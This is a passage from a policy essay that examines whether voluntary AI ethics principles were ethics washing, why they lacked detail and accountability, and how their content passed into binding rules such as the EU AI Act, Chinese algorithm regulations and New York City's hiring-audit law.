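The group also deleted a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become independent of human control or develop consciousness. This time the pressure came from academics. Klöver and Fanta reported that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and Floridi himself had threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. Only a footnote survived. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on some of the proposed text, shared his disappointment. Critics of ethics washing thus disagree about what counts as a distraction. Blue and Hogan think talk of long-term risk helps industry avoid scrutiny, whereas Metzinger counted the section's removal among the guidelines' failures.

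Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, gave a more favourable account. The group adopted its documents by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent, but nobody did. On some of the most controversial points, members did not divide by type of organisation. When commenters on the draft suspected ethics washing, the group set up a small legal team to review the text. The final version says that the guidelines are not meant to replace or discourage regulation.

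These points answer only part of the complaint. Consensus stops industry from imposing a text but lets it block one, which was enough to remove the red lines. Smuha cites artificial general intelligence and a principle of doing good as disputes that cut across the factions, but she does not say how members divided over the red lines. On the other hand, Metzinger signed. In an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

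Smuha also pointed out that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines from the start, so it was unfair to blame the group for delivering them. The group was also asked to recommend policy, and in June 2019 it called on the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns and to consider mandatory audits and advance oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. If industry members had joined the group to prevent regulation, they did not keep it out of these recommendations.

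By the following year, Metzinger's complaint was about the Commission. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, wrote that the Commission had ignored its own experts in its February 2020 white paper. The EU did later ban certain uses of AI by law.

### Intention and effect

Writers on ethics washing often claim both that companies published principles to delay law and that the principles did delay or weaken it, whatever the intent behind them. Either claim could be true without the other. A company might hope to delay a law and fail, and a minister might conclude from a sincere declaration that the problem is already being handled.

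Metzinger's definition concerns only intention. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, think companies set up ethics boards to prevent or narrow regulation, but they also warn that ethical frameworks may undermine law "knowingly or unknowingly".

The evidence about intention is mixed, even in Ochigame's article. In early 2019 Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and founding co-chair of the Partnership on AI, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Both said they had started with better intentions. Ochigame also interviewed Cynthia Dwork, lead author of a paper that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness. Dwork had long worried about discriminatory advertising, and managers at Microsoft encouraged the research because they wanted an advertising service "free of regulatory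 problems", which could equally mean escaping the law or obeying it.

Work on principles can delay work on legislation without anyone planning it, and the expert group is a small example. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 for fear of finishing the ethics guidelines late. Pachl and the head of Digitaleurope, who were jointly responsible for drafting the policy proposals, had to wait until the guidelines were done. The interruption probably had little effect, because the recommendations still came out in June 2019, about when they were due. A larger effect would be harder to show, because it depends on what legislators would have done without any published principles.

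### In defence of ethics

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies use the language of ethics to resist regulation, but objects to critics who conclude that ethics is nothing more than this. If they equate moral philosophy with a corporate ethics board, they lose a way of judging what companies and governments do. Metzinger's own case for red lines, that fundamental rights are not open to negotiation, was a moral argument that somebody had to make before a legislature could act on it.

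Even Wagner later put more weight on cooperation between ethics and law. Delacroix and Wagner describe ethics as the law's "critical best friend" and recommend British healthcare, where ethics and law developed together, as a model. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) argues that criticism of AI can itself become an evasion if it lets people overlook their own responsibility for the values that AI systems embody.

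Companies can also reply that they acted before legislators did. A company that tests its products for bias when no statute requires it has done something useful, even if it also gains publicity. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021) examined what 24 AI companies had done about the principles they endorsed. De Laat concluded that three of the largest had taken valuable steps, mainly by developing software tools and releasing them openly, and were not merely ethics washing. About ten of the companies had publicly said that AI needed government regulation as well as self-regulation.

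This is a fair defence of the three companies but a much weaker one of the other 21. It is also close to what Ochigame described, since the tools were technical adjustments and the companies that wanted regulation mostly wanted it for high-risk uses, as a middle course between no rules and outright bans. The defence does not apply to DeepMind's health data, because data protection law was already in force.

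### What the view predicts

If principles stood in for law, we would expect companies to have kept their promises while doing so cost them little and dropped them when it became expensive. A pledge not to build weapons would last until a valuable military contract was available. Companies would also drop prohibitions more often than values such as fairness, which they can leave on their websites whatever they sell.

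If this view is right, companies should also have lobbied against bills containing their own principles. Ochigame's account gives a more precise prediction, that companies would accept duties to test and document their systems but fight restrictions on selling them. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made a similar point about OpenAI in the institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*. She argued that OpenAI's calls for regulation covered only artificial general intelligence or models above some threshold, which left out everything it was selling at the time.

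The view risks becoming impossible to refute. If a company opposes a bill, critics can say its principles were a sham, and if it supports the bill, they can say it is heading off something tougher. A fairer test is whether the company backed rules that would have restricted products it already sold, or kept a promise after losing business over it. Several clear examples of either would count heavily against the view. The expert group never adopted the red lines, so their deletion shows resistance to a new commitment rather than the breaking of an existing one.

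## The view that principles failed for want of detail and accountability

The red lines were worth fighting over because they named things that developers would have to stop doing. Fairness is much harder to oppose, since a company can promise it without knowing what it will have to do differently. Some critics think that companies may well have meant what they wrote, but that the statements achieved so little mainly because nobody had worked out what the principles required or made anyone responsible for checking that companies followed them.

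Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out the argument in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Floridi and others had noticed that the AI principles closely resembled the four principles of medical ethics: respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. Since the medical principles had shaped how doctors are trained and how hospitals make decisions, the resemblance seemed encouraging. Mittelstadt thought it was misleading, because the principles had worked in medicine thanks to four things AI development lacked.

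### What medicine had

Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health. Professional codes and regulation turn this aim into a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the client's interests first. Mittelstadt argued that strict regulation keeps hospitals from sacrificing patients to balance their budgets. When doctors disagree about what a principle requires, they are at least trying to help the same person. An AI developer often has no equivalent of a patient. For example, a bank may buy credit-scoring software to reduce its losses, and the people the software scores are not the developer's clients.

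Little suggests that this has changed. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) still described companies whose first duty is to shareholders, and cited surveys in which developers reported pressure to put performance ahead of ethics. The problem may be less severe in medical AI, according to *Embedded ethics*, a proposal for bringing ethicists into such projects.

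Medicine also has a long history of learning from its failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses of research subjects in the United States. The American Medical Association's first code, adopted in 1847, was paternalistic, but later versions gave more weight to patients' wishes. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never learn who their systems harmed. In 2019 the codes of their main professional bodies were short and theoretical.

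There has been some progress here. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and found that responsible AI work in industry had become more professionalized and routine, though practitioners still lacked training and support. But the staff of a company department lack the accountability of a profession, because they answer to their employer and no body of their peers can stop them from practising.

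The third advantage was a set of methods for applying principles. Ethics committees, hospital policies and past cases have already settled much of what a principle such as justice requires, so doctors seldom have to reason from it themselves. Mittelstadt pointed out that people who agree on a principle may still disagree on the rules they derive from it. Two companies can both endorse fairness, for example, and reject each other's test for it. Developers now have hundreds of tools for applying AI principles, but few have been shown to work.

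A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise, but a software engineer expelled from a professional body can usually go on writing software. Few of the AI statements made up for this weaker accountability. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* (Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena, 2024) reports that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that keeps an inventory of the statements, found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of more than 160 documents.

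Accountability has probably changed the most since 2019, but for organisations rather than individuals. The EU now has a binding AI law. Kijewski and colleagues also cite Denmark, which requires its largest companies to report on their data-ethics policies, and Canada, whose government made risk assessment mandatory for automated decision-making. None of these measures licenses developers. Mittelstadt had suggested licensing them, starting with those who build high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

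One reply to Mittelstadt, made in *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, is that the four principles express common morality, so they apply to engineers as much as to doctors. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI borrowed the wrong principles. But Mittelstadt's main complaint was that AI lacks institutions such as licensing boards, and common morality does not provide those.

The principles have had critics within medicine too. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* quotes the philosophers Clouser and Gert, who called them "merely names" for a loose collection of things to consider. If they were right, ethical conduct in medicine depended mostly on its institutions, which strengthens Mittelstadt's argument.

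### When two principles conflict

Even a developer who wants to follow every principle may find that they conflict. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, took an example from the House of Lords committee that recommended an AI code. The committee said nobody should deploy a system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it can fully explain its decisions. Some systems diagnose disease more accurately than doctors but cannot fully explain their decisions, so following the rule could lead to avoidable deaths.

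Privacy and fairness can conflict in a similar way. Suppose a company promises to protect job applicants' privacy and to avoid ethnic bias in its hiring software. To protect privacy, it collects as little personal data as possible and does not ask about ethnicity, so it cannot compare how often the software rejects applicants from different ethnic groups. The software could still be biased if it were instructed to ignore ethnicity, an option that the Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* mentions, because an applicant's postcode or school may carry much of the same information.

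The company could ask applicants for their ethnicity, but small groups would still be a problem. If 20 of 1,000 applicants belong to one minority and the software rejects 12 of them, that is 60%, compared with 50% of everyone else. Two fewer rejections would have removed the gap, so the gap could easily be due to chance. To find out, the company would have to collect sensitive data on more people and keep it for longer. It would also have to choose among more than 20 measures of fairness, some of which conflict, according to *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare*.

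Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish strict trade-offs, where more of one value always means less of another, from conflicts that better technology or institutions might remove. The hiring case looks mostly like the second kind, because an independent auditor could hold the ethnicity data and give the employer only the overall comparison. Until someone sets that up, the company has to either delay using the software or accept some loss of privacy or fairness. A statement that lists both values does not specify which option to choose or who is entitled to decide.

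More precise principles, however, tend to apply less widely and win less agreement. The same paper praised industry pledges not to develop autonomous weapons as specific enough to hold people to, but noted that such a pledge covers only one sector and has many dissenters. Nearly everyone can endorse AI for "the benefit of humanity" because the phrase commits them to almost nothing. Drafters who wanted wide agreement therefore had a reason to stay vague, even if they were sincere.

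### Many tools, little evidence that they work

In *From What to How* (2019), Morley, Floridi and colleagues reviewed 425 sources for tools that would help developers apply the principles. They sorted the tools by five principles and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring. The largest group of tools was for explaining a system's decisions during testing. Few tools dealt with a system's effects on individuals once it was in use, and fewer still with its effects on society.

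They suspected that explanation attracted so much work because it looks like a mathematical problem. But a statistical explanation can be accurate and still mislead. A lender that turned down a woman because of her sex could truthfully tell her that she would have got the mortgage with a much higher income. Most of the tools also came with little guidance, and developers needed considerable skill to use them even when the code was free.

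The number of tools has grown a great deal since. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI listed 938 in July 2025, according to *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026). Most concern transparency, fairness or robustness, and few concern security, environmental impact or explainability. The low count for explainability seems to contradict Morley's result, but the OECD counts explainability separately from transparency and Morley's team did not.

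There are now more tools, but little evidence that they work. Kijewski and colleagues examined 17 earlier reviews and found that tool developers rarely reported using a formal design method or checking whether their tools worked in practice. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues collected were controlled experiments. Most ethics tools are also meant for companies to check their own work, not for outsiders to check it, according to research summarised in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025). A company can therefore use one conscientiously without becoming any more accountable.

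### What makes a principle actionable

In *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Stix (2021) asked how drafters could make governments more likely to act on their principles. Stix studied the EU expert group, whose guidelines had already informed the Commission's plans for legislation, and drew a three-part answer from its work.

Stix argued that drafters should first survey the existing technology, law and public understanding, so that they know what is feasible and what is already covered. As a warning, Stix cited a New York City task force on automated decisions, whose weak recommendations critics blamed partly on a lack of resources to find out what the city was using. Next, drafters should include the people AI is likely to harm and consult outsiders before, during and after writing. The EU group tested its checklist after publication through 50 day-long interviews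 with companies, two surveys and an online forum. Lastly, the principles should come with methods for carrying them out, such as testing procedures, audit trails and ways for employees to raise concerns safely.

This is sensible advice, but it rests largely on one successful case. The expert group was appointed by the European Commission, which could propose legislation. Few other drafters had such backing, and it may explain the guidelines' influence better than the consultations do. Stix also acknowledged that the group's membership could have been better balanced.

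### An experiment with a code of ethics

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested directly whether reading principles changes what people decide, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

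Participants imagined that they had just become lead developer at a fictional company. Some, chosen at random, read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The others read that its culture was built on the ACM code, and received a short version of the code and a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, on matters such as collecting user data and being honest with customers, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

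The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers excluded students who had barely looked at the material.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the scenario on user data, 8 of the 29 students who saw the code (28%) chose the first option, compared with 15 of the 34 who did not see it (44%). One such gap among 11 scenarios may well be chance, but with groups this small, the true gap could be about 40 points, or there could be none. In another scenario, about taking company data home, the code had little room to improve the answers because nearly all the students, with or without the code, chose to stay late at work instead.

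The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the study measured what the code added to that message. Participants said what they would do, which may differ from how they would act at work. The fictional company had no penalties or ethics officer, so the study did not test the effect of a code that someone enforces.

Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) which found that having a code alone had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Together with the ACM result, this is reasonable evidence that publishing principles is not enough to change behaviour.

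One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, but some of the other students said they would. McNamara and colleagues suggested that examples from the news might influence developers more than a code, although students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Engineers at Volkswagen had raised objections with management but did not go to the authorities. They apparently knew that something was wrong, so a clearer code would probably not have helped much.

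### Why would a company comply?

The Volkswagen case points to the main objection to this view. A company that profits from ignoring a principle may also ignore a detailed version of it. Kijewski and colleagues themselves asked whether companies will adopt only tools that have "teeth" and help them comply with the law.

Carroll and colleagues replied that customers could provide the motive, because people are more willing to use AI they consider ethical. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between hypothetical AI systems with different ethical features. On average, people cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency. But the largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility, and the researchers took this as support for regulation. Customer demand also does little for people who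 never chose the product, such as job applicants whom an employer's software rejects.

A better reply is that detailed principles can create some pressure to comply, because journalists and employees can tell whether a company published the test results it promised. This works only if someone checks and the company cares what they find. Mittelstadt therefore asked for accountability as well as clearer requirements, and the objection is much weaker against a proposal that includes both.

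The view then depends on who would hold companies to account. A company that gives a committee real power over its products probably intended to behave well anyway, and if a government creates the committee, the principle has become law. The view is a real alternative to the other two only if some private body can impose penalties that companies cannot avoid.

### What the view predicts

If missing methods and accountability were the problem, companies should have followed principles that had both, even without a new law. The best test is to compare commitments within a single company, because its motives are roughly the same for each. A promise with a written procedure and someone responsible for it should have lasted longer than a vague one. If companies dropped even these promises once they became expensive, that would support the critics who called the principles ethics washing.

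If this view is right, companies should also have made more progress on fairness, which has many tools, than on environmental impact, which has few. This second test is weaker, because developers tend to build tools for problems that customers and regulators already ask about.

The example of medicine cannot show whether principles can be made detailed and accountable without law, because courts and government-backed licensing help enforce doctors' duties. Stem-cell research is a closer precedent, because journals controlled publication, which scientists needed.

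## Did binding law take its content from the principles?

The European Union can press companies harder than journals can, because it can keep a product off its market. It applied that pressure to AI in the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). The Act bans some uses of AI, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems such as those that sort job applications or score borrowers, and requires disclosure for chatbots and synthetic media. Smuha noted in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that governments elsewhere were mostly still issuing guidelines and recommendations.

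The drafting record links the Act to the principles fairly directly. The European Commission published its expert group's guidelines in April 2019, a white paper in February 2020 and a proposed law in April 2021. In the memorandum accompanying the proposal, the Commission described the requirements for high-risk systems as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines" of the group. The final text also refers to the guidelines in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law without creating duties. Recital 7, on the European Commission's *Recital 7* page, states that the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account.

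The guidelines therefore influenced the Act. It is harder to tell how much of each requirement became a legal duty, and how much of the Act would have been the same without the expert group.

### Seven requirements, unequally treated

Recital 27 of the EU AI Act lists all seven of the group's requirements. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* page calls them "non-binding" and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Only the Act's articles are legally binding, and they cover some requirements much more fully than others.

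| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Main duty in the Act | What the duty leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to monitor a high-risk system, override it and stop it (Article 14) | The broader aim of supporting people's autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, testing, and suitable accuracy and cybersecurity (Articles 9 and 15) | Any fixed level of acceptable risk |
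| Privacy and data governance | Checks on the quality and suitability of data (Article 10) | Privacy itself, which stays under data-protection law |
| Transparency | Logs and instructions for high-risk systems (Articles 12 and 13); disclosure of chatbots and synthetic media (Article 50) | A general duty to make AI explainable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | A search for bias in the data, and steps to correct it (Article 10) | Inclusive design, which is voluntary |
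| Societal and environmental well-being | Very little | Most of the requirement |
| Accountability | Technical documentation, conformity assessment, incident reports and fines (Articles 11, 43, 73 and 99) | An outside audit for most systems |

Fairness is an example of a value that became more precise in law. A provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must examine its data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It must also take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system is meant to be used. An inspector can ask for records of all this. But the article doesn't specify how representative the data must be in numerical terms, or choose among the competing statistical measures of fairness.

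The law also settles part of the conflict between privacy and fairness. To test for bias, a company may need data on ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current Act, includes a new Article 4a that lets a company process such data to find and correct bias if no other data would do. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Before 2026 this permission covered only providers of high-risk systems, but it now extends to companies that use them and to other AI systems. No other party may receive or access the data, which appears to rule out giving them to an independent auditor.

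The Act's transparency provisions changed during the legislative process. Burri observed in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* that the 2021 proposal contained no right to an explainable system. The final Act added a narrower right in Article 86. A person significantly affected by a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is closer to what the Asilomar participants wanted for courts than to IEEE's demand that the basis of any particular decision always be discoverable.

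Of the principles, societal and environmental well-being contributed least to the Act. Article 1 names environmental protection among the Act's purposes, but the risk-management duty in Article 9 covers only risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". A company could therefore complete the procedure without considering how much electricity its system uses. Article 95 leaves environmental sustainability and inclusive design to voluntary codes of conduct. The Act does require developers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption, and its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to the environment, but neither provision obliges anyone to use less energy. The Act contains still less on AI's effects on society and democracy, which the expert group had also placed under this heading.

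Accountability is the only one of the seven principles that recital 27 names without explaining, yet a large share of the Act deals with it. In most cases, providers assess their own conformity. Burri pointed out that Article 9 also lets them judge which remaining risks are acceptable, though a court might later disagree. Self-assessment under the Act is stricter than the guidelines' checklist, because regulators will be able to fine a provider for a false or missing assessment once the high-risk duties apply. It is still much weaker than the professional licensing that Mittelstadt had in mind.

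### Product-safety and data-protection law

Burri compared the proposal's duties with the ethics statements, including those from Asilomar, Montreal and IEEE, and found "compelling evidence of norm diffusion", the spread of norms into national and EU law without a treaty. The duties on data, transparency and robustness mirrored the statements, although the statements had mostly warned against bias and seldom covered data management in such detail. Most of the procedural duties did not match anything in the statements. A 2017 statement from the Association for Computing Machinery had called for auditable records, but none of the statements had called for a comprehensive risk-management system. Burri helped write the law chapter of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and so had some stake in the statements' influence, which makes the finding that they did not call for such a system more persuasive.

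The AI Act's risk-management system has an obvious source in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. That regulation already required manufacturers to "establish, implement, document and maintain" a risk-management system. It described risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the device's lifecycle, and required the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall risk, to be "judged acceptable". Article 9 of the AI Act repeats all three formulas almost word for word. Shared wording this distinctive would show a principle statement's influence if it came from one, but this wording came from product-safety law.

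Most of what makes the Act's duties checkable comes from product-safety law, though the expert group may have supplied the list of subjects. Providers carry out a conformity assessment and apply the CE mark, which also appears on toys and lifts. Market surveillance authorities can order a system's withdrawal. Several of the Act's definitions refer to earlier laws on standards and market surveillance.

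Data-protection law accounts for another part. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, people can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. These rules were already law when the expert group chose human oversight as its first requirement. The AI Act, however, adds duties for the company that designs the system. In *The ontological congruency in the EU’s data protection and data processing legislation*, Grozdanovski (2023) treats the two laws as products of one method, in which legislators select values and then express them as binding obligations.

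The expert group had also based its guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Some of the Act's content therefore started in law, passed through the non-binding guidelines, and returned to law with more detail. Wagner had worried that the non-binding stage would weaken existing rights. The EU added duties and left the GDPR in place, though that does not show the non-binding stage was necessary.

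Without the guidelines, the EU could probably still have written a law on high-risk AI from these materials, with risk management, documentation and some protection against discrimination. The law would have been less likely to group its requirements in the same way. This gives limited support to the view that principles prepared the way for law, since the guidelines influenced which topics the law covered more than the duties it imposed.

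### Which red lines came back

Four of the uses that Metzinger and Bergmann listed as red lines for the expert group had very different legal outcomes.

Article 5 now bans social scoring, and in one respect it goes further than the red line. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only public authorities, but the final ban applies to companies too. It applies only when a score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a context unrelated to the one where the data came from.

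The ban on facial identification is much narrower. It covers only "real-time" identification in public places for law enforcement, and governments may still let police use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. Police normally need advance authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. Article 50 deals with covert AI by requiring disclosure. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

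The proposal contained four bans, and the final Act contains eight. Legislators added bans on untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition at work and in schools, the use of biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions, and predictions of crime based solely on profiling. These additions do not match the list that industry members had kept out of the guidelines. They came more from the two years of parliamentary work after the proposal and from controversies over particular products.

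Older law had reached the "enforced" stage on face scraping, with heavy fines, before the AI Act's ban took effect. In 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that had built a database of billions of faces from the internet, €30.5 million under the GDPR.

The ninth ban has the weakest connection to the principles. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The latter are often called "nudifier" apps. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, justified the ban by the spread of such systems since 2024. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system meant to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. These systems violate general principles about dignity and harm, but none of the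 main statements of 2016 to 2019 had singled them out.

### What applied in December 2026

The amendment also postponed the duties that draw most on the guidelines. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announcement, members approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

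| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking by generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on nudifier apps and AI-generated child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
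| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators gave two reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. For machinery, they went further and removed the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead write equivalent ones under the separate machinery regulation by August 2028.

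Many systems will remain exempt for a while after December 2027. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A company that sells hiring software therefore has a reason to release a version in November 2027 and avoid significant changes to it, although the need for frequent updates may make that impractical.

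*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU has only given itself more time. This complaint from a critic of the Act is useful evidence that the duties traced above mostly survived. One exception is the duty on AI literacy, which was weakened. Companies used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now they only have to take measures to support staff in developing that understanding. Lawmakers can thus weaken a commitment after it becomes binding, as companies can with their own principles.

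The transparency duties did begin on 2 August 2026, and Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) briefing explains that they cover systems regardless of when they came onto the market. Four duties make up Article 50:

- Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. This was the duty with a four-month transition for older systems.
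- Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it.
- Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, or to write published text on matters of public interest, must disclose this. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Nobody has to go back and label material published before August. Soft law is also in use again, now as a supplement to the binding duty. The Commission issued non-binding guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, and companies can use a voluntary code on AI-generated content to help show that they comply, according to the law firm CMS. The code has a more demanding role than most codes had in 2019, because a company that ignores it must still meet the duty in some other way.

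A breach of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and a breach of the bans up to €35 million or 7%. Penalties for breaching the first eight bans had been available since August 2025, but by early December 2026 there was no public record of a fine under the Act. That is unsurprising for the newest duties, such as the nudifier ban, which the law firm Claeys & Engels dates to 2 December and which had applied for three days. The lack of fines for the older bans is harder to interpret. Companies may have stopped the banned practices, or the national authorities, which were set up late, may not have looked for breaches.

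The Act's transparency duties and bans have therefore reached the binding law stage of the five-stage scale, and none has clearly reached enforcement. The high-risk duties are law, but nobody can yet penalise a company for breaching them.

### The OECD's definition travelled furthest

The clearest borrowing from a principle statement is in Article 3 of the AI Act, which defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as forecasts, texts or decisions. With minor changes in order and wording, this is the definition the OECD adopted in November 2023, when it revised the one in its 2019 principles. The Commission's 2021 proposal had relied instead on a list of programming techniques in an annex. In a recital to the final Act, legislators said they wanted to align the term closely with the work of international organisations.

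Other legislators have borrowed the OECD's definition. The US Congress put the 2019 wording, almost unchanged, into the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Council of Europe used the 2023 version in its AI convention of 2024, and Texas used a close variant in its AI law of 2025.

This shows that text from a principle statement can spread through binding law in a few years. But the OECD's definition spread without its fairness principle. A definition only settles which systems a law covers, and legislators can attach almost any duties to it. The Texas law, for instance, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect alone does not prove that intent. The EU's law will require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias regardless of their intent.

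That may be why the definition spread so easily. Because companies sell across borders, governments gain from describing the same technology in the same words, and they give up little by doing so. They would have to give up much more to agree on what companies owe the people affected.

### China's principles and its binding rules

China had two national-level sets of principles to draw on. A few weeks after the Beijing principles appeared in May 2019, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight more, including harmony, fairness, privacy, safety and controllability, and shared responsibility. China then introduced binding rules faster than Europe did, but for one kind of service at a time.

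The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, repeat the 2019 committee's "fairness and justice" as a general principle but also add specific duties. Platforms must let users switch off personalised recommendations, may not use algorithms to impose unreasonable price differences on consumers, and must protect the rights of workers scheduled by algorithms, such as couriers. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government. Rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to take measures against discrimination when they select training data. Since September 2025, providers have also had to attach visible labels to much AI-generated content and put hidden labels in the files' metadata.

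The general wording on fairness and privacy from 2019 became requirements a regulator can check. But as in Europe, much of the detail came from another source. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, already prohibited unreasonable price discrimination by automated decisions and required companies to offer marketing that does not target personal characteristics.

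China's rules also had a source with no parallel in the EU guidelines. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, traces the recommendation rules to the Communist Party's concern that news apps were weakening its control over what people read. The protections for workers came later, after public anger about the treatment of delivery drivers. The generative AI rules also require providers to uphold "core socialist values". None of these rules imposes a duty to avoid a malicious race or to study the risks of superintelligence, which were the distinctive parts of the Beijing principles.

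In *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) coded policy documents from 2017 to 2024 and reported that China's emphasis on binding legislation rose by 50%, the largest increase among the jurisdictions compared. The figure is based on how often documents mention such measures, so it is weak evidence of how strict they are. Enforcement is a better indicator of strictness. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China reported that a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. The campaign was aimed largely at illegal content and unregistered services, which suggests that the authorities enforce rules that matter for political and social control more readily than a general duty of fairness.

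### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 provides a longer record of what happens after a fairness principle becomes enforceable. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. Penalties run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

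The audit is specific enough to satisfy critics of vague principles. For each sex and each racial or ethnic category, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. This method comes from American employment law, where federal guidelines of 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's law, however, sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

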